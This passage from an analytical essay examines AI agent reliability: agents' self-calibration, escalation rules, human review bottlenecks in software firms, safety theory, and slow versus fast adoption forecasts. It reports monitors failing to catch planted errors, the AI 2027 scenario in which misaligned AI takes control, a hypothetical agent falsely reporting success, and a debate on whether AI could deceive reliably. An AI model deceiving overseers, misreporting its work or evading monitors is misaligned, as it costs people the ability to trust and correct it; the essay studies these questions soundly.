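| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agents that had seen only the problem, before anyone had written a patch, did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64. The difference could be due to chance, but it appeared with all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reading a plausible patch reassures the agent. In one case where the patch failed, an agent that had seen only the problem put the chance of success at 45% and correctly identified the main risk, while an agent that had seen the finished patch put it at 82%.

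Agents that answer research questions can judge their own success much more accurately, but only at the end. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to rate their confidence at every step of long web searches. The final ratings had an average discrimination of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal tested averaged above 0.60. Many of the questions contain several clues that the right answer must fit, so an agent can often tell when it has found the answer, whereas code that looks right may still fail a test the agent hasn't seen.

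An agent's confidence in its individual steps can't replace confidence in the whole job. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and reports 90% confidence in each, so that it is perfectly calibrated on every step. The chance that it gets all ten right is 35% if the errors are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and zero if no two ever occur in the same job. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and shows that errors within real runs do depend on one another. It also reports that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

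Training can help agents judge when they are likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a simulated household task. The agent's average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is what a firm needs to know when deciding whether to send a particular draft.

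### What good flags save

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the reports she reads, but she has time for only 200, so the agent flags the 200 it considers most doubtful. The result depends on how well it discriminates:

| Reports she reads | Wrong reports among them | Errors she catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 that the agent flags at random (discrimination 0.5) | 20 | 14 | 86 |
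| 200 flagged with discrimination 0.58 | 34 | 24 | 76 |
| 200 flagged with discrimination 0.85 | 83 | 58 | 42 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The figures come from the formula for the agent's discrimination, (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is the share of its wrong reports that it flags, *b* is the share of its sound reports that it flags, and ties count as half.

With good flags, the reviewer reads a fifth of the reports and catches more than four fifths of the errors she would catch by reading them all. She would have to read about 830 randomly chosen reports to catch the same 58 errors, so the flags save her 630 readings, or 105 hours at ten minutes each. Flags with a discrimination of 0.58, as in the coding experiment, save only about 140 readings. Random flags save none, because she could pick 200 reports at random herself.

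Even with the good flags, 17 of the 800 reports that nobody reads are wrong, and these are the ones the agent was most sure about. The firm won't learn how many errors it is missing unless someone also reads a random sample of the unflagged reports.

An agent must also decide how doubtful a case has to be before it asks for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from two costs. If a person's review costs *c*ᵣ and an uncaught error costs *c*ₑ, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is above

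1 − *c*ᵣ/*c*ₑ

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 75%. If an error costs $500, the threshold rises to 99%. This rule assumes that the reviewer always corrects the error. If she catches only a share *d* of errors and never spoils correct work, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*ᵣ/(*d* × *c*ₑ). With a detection rate of 70%, the 75% threshold falls to 64%, because a reviewer who misses errors is worth consulting less often.

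DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and told the models how accurate a simple prediction would be in each case. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, escalated half when the stated accuracy was 91%, and two other models seemed likely to escalate most cases at any accuracy. Neither size nor design predicted a model's threshold. A firm that replaces one model with another could therefore double its reviewers' workload, or stop receiving doubtful cases, without changing its instructions.

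*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) identifies a different problem. In a task where failure was costly, the models it tested made roughly rational choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Both problems could exist at once, so a firm would need to measure both.

Instructions and training can correct some of this. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave GPT-5-mini the relative costs and more time to reason, the share of its decisions that followed the rule rose from 65% to 87%. They also trained a smaller model to work out the costs explicitly, and it followed the rule almost perfectly. When they stopped telling it how accurate the prediction was, its score fell to about 84%, because it had learned the calculation but made up the missing figure.

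Monitoring can send few cases to people and still miss errors. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a monitoring system on 220 runs of an early-stage audit agent with artificial documents. Most of the researchers work for the company Reins AI. The system sent only about 2% of its findings to people. But the researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors couldn't distinguish those runs from clean ones. The parts of the audit system fitted together so badly that their faults hid the planted errors. Reading the findings sent to people would not have led reviewers to those errors.

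### Whether more safeguards help

Flags and reviewers add parts to a system, and researchers who study organisations have long disagreed about whether the extra parts make it more reliable. The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one fault leads to the next before anyone can step in.

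At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Perrow argues that a safeguard can make matters worse because it too can interact with the other parts of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

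A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts examined flight operations on aircraft carriers. Nobody on or off the ship can know the content and sequence of every task, so safety can't depend on one person's plan. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop flight operations, and isn't penalised if the alarm proves false. In air traffic control, controllers with less to do come and watch an overloaded colleague's screen. On this view, overlapping checks do help, as long as people keep looking for trouble and feel free to speak.

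Those conditions are fragile. In 2001, the reliable culture aboard the submarine USS Greeneville became unreliable within hours. The submarine surfaced under a Japanese fishing-school ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, notes that two crew members did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required it.

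*Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered particular units, such as the flight deck, which may not represent the whole organisation. It also retells the story of an artillery drill in which nobody could explain one of the steps until an old soldier recognised it as holding the horses, which the army no longer used.

Researchers in resilience engineering, which Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others founded in the 2000s, study why work usually goes right. They argue that people constantly adjust to conditions that the procedures don't describe. A safeguard therefore helps if it gives people more time or better information, but does harm if it prevents useful adjustments. For example, a drug cabinet that dispenses only for patients on the ward's list prevents some mix-ups, but delays treatment for a new patient who isn't on the list yet.

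The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave her the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. She gets less practice, and few people can pay close attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the operator may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced. The reviewer in the worked example also gets less practice, because she sees only the 200 most doubtful reports, and her successor may never have written or read an ordinary one.

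These theories lead to different advice about the same safeguard. Suppose a firm adds a second agent that can block any payment the first one makes. The high-reliability researchers would expect this to help if somebody keeps asking what both agents might miss. Under Perrow's theory, the second agent could cause new kinds of accident, such as mistaking the monthly payroll for fraud and leaving everyone unpaid. Resilience engineers would want the staff to be able to override the second agent. Bainbridge would want the staff to keep making some payments by hand, so that they still can if both agents fail.

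The evidence does not settle the disagreement, because complexity and tight coupling are easy to find after an accident, and the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near-accidents to side mostly with Perrow.

Most office work allows more time to catch mistakes than running a reactor does, because a mistaken draft can sit in someone's inbox until a colleague reads it. Agents can remove this protection by acting on their own drafts within seconds. A firm can easily restore some of it, for instance by holding every large payment for a day. Perrow's objection applies less to a delay than to a second agent, since a delay gives people time to check the work without adding another decision that could go wrong.

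### What agents now contribute

Agents can notice problems that nobody listed for them, but it helps to tell them to look. Kaddour and colleagues asked some of their reviewing agents to find bugs before estimating whether a patch worked. One patch, which failed, was supposed to make a library website display a new identifier. An agent with the ordinary instructions gave it an 85% chance of success. An agent told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

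The results across all 100 problems were weaker. With GPT-5.2-Codex, searching for bugs lowered the agent's confidence in good and bad patches about equally, so the agent got no better at telling them apart. With the other two models, confidence fell more for the bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance. Searching for bugs also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

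Agents also recover from some of their own mistakes. In the web searches that Li and colleagues studied, agents often abandoned one line of enquiry for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, they did so in 87% of runs, about eight times per run on average. This partly explains why confidence halfway through was a poor guide to the outcome. An agent with low confidence in its current approach may find a better one, so a supervisor who stopped it then would lose some good work. Li and colleagues got better results by letting each agent finish and restarting those whose final confidence was low. Even with frequent changes of course, the agents answered only 32% of the BrowseComp questions correctly.

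Recovery from outside faults looks better still, since most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when tools failed, but the test was mild. It disrupted 20% of tool calls, and the published outline of the program shows the testing software itself retrying each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If it ran as described, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures. These were also familiar faults, such as timeouts and garbled replies, for which engineers have standard remedies. They are very different from an event that nobody anticipated, such as the request for an onion contract that only a human employee recognised as illegal.

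Agents are worse than people at learning from experience on their own, because the underlying model normally doesn't change between tasks. Many harnesses now let agents keep notes, but keeping notes doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the right lesson. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions after experiencing their own failures, while others did not. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that agents tend to copy what they did on similar past tasks, including their mistakes. An agent that saves a bad solution may therefore repeat it more consistently than an agent with no memory.

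In the port of Bun, Sumner did much of this learning for the agents. If a firm instead lets its agents write their own lessons, someone has to check those lessons as well as their work.

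## The diffusion bottleneck: removed or moved to checking

Skilled people spend time checking agents' work and the lessons agents write for themselves. The argument's fifth premise is that this checking and the rest of the scaffolding are affordable at scale. A diffusion bottleneck is the step that limits how fast an existing technology comes into productive use. If agents' unreliability is the bottleneck, affordable scaffolding would remove it. But if the scaffolding needs many hours of skilled work, those hours could become the next bottleneck.

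### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so AI's transformative effects will take decades. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists some of these limits, including safety, organisational change, laws and norms, and the gap between capability and reliability, and gives self-driving cars as an example of slow progress. He also argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption also slows improvement, because developers see less of how their systems fail at work.

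Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. Dependable motors were not enough for big gains, which came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which later restates the essay, adds that unreliability is not the only obstacle, because companies also have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation.

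Someone who believes that scaffolding can make agents dependable might therefore give Narayanan and Kapoor one of three answers. The most optimistic is that scaffolding removes the obstacle to adoption, so firms can adopt agents about as fast as they can buy them. A more cautious answer is that checking becomes the new obstacle, because agents produce work faster than anyone can review it. The third is that the new obstacle is redesigning organisations and deciding who is responsible for what, in which case even cheap and accurate checks would not make adoption quick.

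### What review does to a tenfold gain

Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change to a program, and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If AI cuts the writing to 0.4 hours, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.4. Output per hour of work rises 3.6 times, although writing is ten times as fast. In general,

gain in output = (*w* + *r*) / (*w*/*a* + *r*′)

where *w* and *r* are the original writing and review times, *a* is how many times faster writing becomes, and *r*′ is the time people spend on review afterwards. Even if writing took no time at all, output could rise only fivefold in this example. If AI-written changes are longer or less familiar and take two hours to review, output rises 2.1 times and could never rise more than 2.5 times.

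The picture changes again when AI does part of the review:

| Arrangement | Writing (hours) | Human review (hours) | Output per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AI speeds up writing | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| The same, but each review takes two hours | 0.4 | 2 | 2.1 |
| AI does half of that review | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| A person reviews only one change in five | 0.4 | 0.4 on average | 6.3 |
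| No person reviews anything | 0.4 | 0 | 12.5 |

These gains assume that people can switch between writing and reviewing. Without AI, a team of four writers and one reviewer produces one change an hour. With AI, the writers could produce ten an hour, but the reviewer can still review only one, so the team's output doesn't rise. To reach the gain of 3.6, the team would have to spend more than 70% of its time on review, so even the simplest version of the checking problem requires some reorganisation.

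The table also leaves out the harm that faults do. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 10% of the agent's work is wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the faults she could find. Two hours of review then prevent 0.07 faults on average, so reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing only if a fault does the firm more harm than losing about 29 hours of work.

If an agent flags the most doubtful 200 of every 1,000 changes with a discrimination of 0.85, reading those 200 catches 58 faults, which is worthwhile if a missed fault would waste at least about 7 hours. Reading the other 800 would catch only 12 more faults, which is worthwhile only if each would waste more than about 130 hours. With a discrimination of 0.58, like that of the best coding agent described earlier, the two thresholds are 17 and 35 hours. More accurate flags therefore make it reasonable to skip most human review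 across a much wider range of work.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. He measured output by how many of each engineer's changes were "merged", or accepted into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for other trends using colleagues whose AI use did not change at the time.

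The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase, as the researchers' preferred estimate is that it raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average increase since adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither figure is statistically significant at the usual level, but these methods may understate a gain that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

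Human review did not keep pace with the number of changes, which rose 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 39% of changes at first and 21% by the end, and in their other reviews they approved the change without commenting.

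Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many changes as before had no human review. AI greatly increased the amount of code, but the number of changes with a human comment rose by only about two thirds. The number of reviewers grew by almost as much, so the amount of careful reading per reviewer barely changed.

Changes that people did examine closely also took longer. Among those with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before volume began to climb. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than similar changes by the same developers. These times include waiting, so they don't show how many hours the reviewers worked. The company kept pace mainly by having people closely review a smaller share of its changes.

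The available measures show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that merged fell from 91% to 85%, while the share of "reverts", which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or human reviewers may never have caught many, since they had already been approving about half of all changes without comment.

Or the faults may not have surfaced yet. Revert counts don't capture security holes or code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or customer complaints. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than changes overall, about 2.6 times compared with 1.8 times. The records don't show whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

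The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new projects. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the increase was only 12% and could have been due to chance. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $19 per change. This is cheap compared with an hour of an engineer's attention, so premise five depends mostly on how much attention each change still needs from engineers.

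### From written code to released software

Customers cannot use a merged change until it is released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from writing code to releasing it. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

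Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of "commits", or saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Developers worked on only 50% more projects, and releases rose by only 30%. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release themselves, so the release figure excludes them, and it is fairer to compare it with the 140% increase in commits.

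Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that the next stage adds. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another: it is zero if they must combine in fixed proportions and infinite if they are interchangeable. A single stage with equal weights gives an idea of what 0.25 means. If *A* is the output from the stage before and *H* is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, the stage produces

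*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* rises by 140% and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 23%. If *A* then becomes unlimited, *Y* is only 26% above its starting level. At that point, extra human effort, or a tool that takes over part of that effort, would raise output far more than any amount of additional code.

The study does not show that checking is the whole bottleneck, because the later stages also include planning, testing and deciding what to offer. Counting releases also misses any increase in their size, and a team that releases once a month may have no reason to release more often. The data come mostly from public projects and exclude software that companies use internally. Some of the measured gains may reflect developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy, since users of Docker, a tool without AI, also made 23% more commits after adopting it.

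Customers can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have had time to find them. Even perfect scaffolding would not help people find new apps or give them more time to use them.

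### Why some organisations gain more than others

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on nearly 5,000 responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, describes AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. According to Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, teams that used AI delivered more, but often with less stability. By contrast, the revert rate stayed flat at the company that He and colleagues studied. The DORA survey relies on what people report, however, and cannot establish that AI caused the instability.

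DORA's latest report, published in 2026, covers the return on investment in AI. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), DORA warns that many organisations become less productive for a time after adopting AI. Developers need time to learn new ways of working and have to review more code thoroughly. Testing and approval can also become bottlenecks unless the organisation expands them in advance. DORA advises firms to budget for this dip and treat it as a normal part of the transition. The report therefore supports both the checking answer and the redesign answer, though DORA expects the problem to be temporary.

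Surveys of developers also suggest that the bottleneck has moved to checking. In a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by the toolmaker JetBrains, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster and 58% said they needed more time to review AI output, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. In a survey of 1,155 developers by the software company Atlassian, 49% spent four or more hours a week managing AI tools, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*. The share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. However, people are poor judges of their own time savings, and the fall may partly reflect higher expectations.

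Logs avoid that problem but have others. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that tests and releases software automatically, analysed nearly 28 million runs of its service from September 2025. The busiest 5% of teams nearly doubled their daily runs in a year, while the median team increased them by 4%. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the analysis, adds that the median team did 15% more runs on code still in development but 7% fewer on the main version, which teams release from. Runs on the main version succeeded 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in five years.

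These firms sell remedies for the problem they describe. A run is also a poor unit of output, because a change that fails and needs another attempt counts twice. Even so, the wide spread between teams suggests that access to AI models doesn't determine the gain, since most teams could buy the same ones. The best teams may have better tests, or they may have adopted AI earlier and more heavily.

Spotify, the music-streaming company, is one example of redesign. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, its monitoring of running software and its capacity to undo faulty releases as the number of merged changes more than doubled. Better monitoring and quick reversal reduce the harm from errors that get through but don't catch more errors before release, so in the earlier notation they lower *h* rather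 than raise *d*. A company that can undo a bad change in a minute has less need to review changes before release, but a hospital often can't reverse a mistake, and a bank often can't recover money it has sent to the wrong account.

### Deploying without checking

Firms that find checking too expensive can check less instead of slowing down. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that competition will push them to check less. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result rises when it takes longer to learn whether the work was right, and when people who can judge it are scarce and expensive. For some tasks, verification can become too expensive to be worthwhile even though it remains technically possible.

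Early AI products did well where the two costs did not diverge. Anyone can see whether a picture is what they asked for, but an agent that reorganises a company's accounts over several days is much harder to judge. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to use such agents anyway and to let hidden risks accumulate. On this view, the cost of checking barely slows adoption but makes the work less reliable. The calculation with flags supports part of their argument, since reviewing everything often wasted money even for a firm that paid for every fault. A firm whose customers bear some of the loss will check even less.

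Surveys by the news site VentureBeat suggest that many firms already let agents change production systems, the ones that customers or staff rely on, without human review. The share was 75% in the July 2026 survey and 56% in the August one. A fall that large in one month is more likely to come from differences between the surveys than from a change in practice. Letting agents make some changes without review is also different from letting them make any change.

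*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, both before and after coding agents became common. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for contributors classed as "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once, dropped below 30%, or to 40% in projects that were active throughout. But people had reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before such agents existed, so part of the difference reflects who uses agents most heavily.

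Other studies of open-source projects differ on how closely people look at AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person and an AI together were closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little responsibility for a project got faster approval than its core members. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' changes merged faster on average than people's, though changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments. Agents' changes may have merged faster because people give agents smaller and better-defined tasks. If so, light review may be sensible for those tasks but a bad precedent for larger ones.

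### Legal services

Software firms can mostly decide how much to check, but lawyers can't, and their clients depend on decisions by courts and opponents. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks between more capable AI and cheaper access to justice.

One bottleneck is regulation. Rules against practising law without a licence can keep an AI system from advising a client directly, and other rules restrict what kinds of business may offer legal services. A second bottleneck is that litigation is adversarial. If AI lets one side write three times as many motions, the other side can use it to answer them all. Each may spend as much as before, and neither is more likely to win. The third is human oversight, since lawyers have to check what AI writes and judges have to decide the case. If both sides send the judge three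 times as many pages, she becomes the bottleneck, and delays get worse.

Only the last of these obstacles has much to do with reliability. A model that never invented a citation could still be barred from advising clients, and two sides using perfect models could still have an expensive dispute. Curl and colleagues therefore make the strongest case for the redesign answer, because removing the obstacles requires changing rules and procedures that no single law firm controls. However, they argue from incentives and do not measure what has happened to prices.

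Their argument also applies less well to some legal work. Two companies that want to agree on a routine contract gain if both can draft and check it faster. A tenant who only needs to understand a letter from her landlord does not have to wait for a judge. In these cases, the obstacle may shrink quickly once the advice is dependable and the law permits it.

### When AI also does the checking

The natural reply to the checking answer is that AI will speed up review too, since review is a task like any other. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from a fifth to more than four fifths in little over a year, and the company began to approve some changes automatically. In the port of Bun, agents checked every line, which no team of people could have done in 11 days. If AI keeps taking over review, *r*′ in the formula shrinks and the gain in output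 approaches the gain in writing speed.

How far this can go depends on how accurate the AI reviewers are and how many errors they share with the agents whose work they read. Both varied widely in the earlier examples. The flat revert rate is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't measure what the AI reviewers missed. The company could find out by having engineers check a random sample of the changes no person had reviewed, as with the unflagged reports in the earlier example.

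Even with automated checking, a firm must also settle who decides what the software should do and who answers for a failure, but it can make many of those decisions once for a whole class of work. A bank might let an agent refund up to $50 without approval and require a named manager to approve anything larger. Writing such rules can be slow because it takes judgement and negotiation, but the bank does not have to repeat the work for every refund.

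The evidence that scaffolding removes the bottleneck would be strong if finished, useful products increased nearly as fast as written code, while people spent less time on each product and customers suffered no more harm. This evidence would have to come from ordinary firms as well as enthusiastic ones. Current figures for releases and app use fall well short of this standard, although the release data do not include what autonomous agents can do.

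If checking is the main obstacle, gains should be largest where checking takes little effort, as it did for Bun, which already had tens of thousands of tests. Output should also jump when a team gets a better checker and nothing else changes. An employer could test this by giving an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams and counting both their finished work and their faults. Randomised trials of AI tools have become difficult to run. METR found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. METR (2026) believes that developers now gain more from AI, but considers its newer experiment unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Few would refuse to join the reviewer trial, because everyone would keep their usual tools.

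If the redesign answer is right, firms with the same models and checks will still gain very different amounts, and the gains will arrive only after they change how they work. The results of He and colleagues appear to fit this, but their data cannot show whether the gains came from practice or from better models. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and took about nine months to double, and better models came out during those months. When the researchers tried to separate the two effects, a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to raise output as much as the real release dates did.

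Demirer and colleagues reached a different conclusion by studying developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their output held fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to the model rather than to practice. If they are right, a firm that adopts AI late can catch up quickly by buying the newest model. If practice and reorganisation matter more, it will have to go through the same slow months as earlier adopters.

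## What follows for AI takeover and slow-diffusion scenarios

Forecasts of how AI will change the world depend partly on how soon agents can work dependably without supervision. Two forecasts from April 2025 differ sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread over decades, partly because agents are too unreliable for long unsupervised work. "AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a Californian research group. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), agents in the scenario become better than people at virtually every task within two years. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems whose aims differ from their developers' take control from humanity.

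If scaffolding can make error-prone agents dependable, the errors of individual agents are no longer a reason to accept the slow forecast, though the evidence on adoption still provides several others. The fast forecast becomes more plausible, because developers could rely on thousands of agents without first perfecting each one. Hostile agents might also use these methods to avoid mistakes, as might the people guarding against them.

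### A company of copies

In "AI 2027", a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a coding agent by March 2027. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, but OpenBrain's progress on algorithms becomes only four times as fast because other steps hold it back. Human engineers stay on to manage the agents. Six months later, 300,000 copies of a newer model form a "corporation within a corporation" and think about 50 times as fast as humans.

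The scenario depends on large teams of agents working well together, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the experiments described earlier, some teams did better than a single agent at work they could split up, but all did worse at step-by-step planning. Copies also share errors, so 300,000 of them should gain less from reviewing one another than the same number of people would. However, the scenario depends more on the ability of each copy than on organisation. In it, each copy of the newer model is already a better AI researcher than any human, and may need less checking.

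### Where the two camps disagree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay for Asterisk, sets out views that the two camps share. They agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough.

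Neither camp would be very surprised if AI agents still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to London by accident. An AI agent might fail to navigate the website, book nothing and report that it had succeeded.

High benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement, because both camps expected them. Both thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Narayanan and Kapoor think such benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a job. Kokotajlo's group agrees there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

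Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of Kokotajlo's group. The two groups still disagree about how long the faults will last. Kokotajlo's group thinks developers will fix them, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. Kokotajlo's group also expects AI to take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through use in the real world, which limits the pace.

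Scaffolding could make agents useful before anyone fixes their faults. A travel company can have a program check that the ticket exists and is for Paris, which would catch both mistakes in the example. The two camps partly agree, since they expect agents to be reliable enough wherever people can reasonably verify the work. They also think agents may still be unsuitable in 2029 for settings that demand high assurance. Dependable results alone would not amount to strong AGI, because the whole system would also have to learn and adapt as well as the best people do.

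*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not AI. A technology could take decades to reach most offices and still be unlike anything before it. That is a fair point about slow adoption, but agents' inconsistency on repeated tasks is evidence about the agents themselves.

The same reply challenges counting people and AI as one system. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. The reply says that human partners stopped adding anything to the best chess programs around 2013. If the same happened in other work, human review would no longer lower the error rate, and scaffolding would have to consist mostly of machines. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the chess result to speed and think people are already close to the limit of what is possible in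 many other fields. The reply answers with protein structure prediction, where it says people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. However, chess and protein structure prediction both have right answers to check against, unlike many jobs.

### Barak and Karnofsky on reliable deception

Two years before these forecasts, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* by Karnofsky (2023) recommended work on alignment, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. (An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend.) In the comments, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, questioned whether AI could be reliable enough to deceive people consistently. He noted that GPT-4 still made mistakes when multiplying moderately large numbers, and that developers needed huge efforts to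 get from 95% reliability to 99% and then to 99.9%. If they could not make AI nearly perfect at the tasks they had trained it for, he saw no reason to expect it to be nearly perfect at deception.

Karnofsky agreed that the AI of 2023 wasn't very reliable at anything, including deception. But he expected reliability to improve, because companies want dependable products and larger models with better data tend to make fewer errors, and he called this improvement a double-edged sword.

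Barak replied with a comparison from computer science. If a program is usually right and its errors are independent, a majority vote over repeated runs makes errors fall exponentially. When developers scale up a neural network, errors fall much more slowly:

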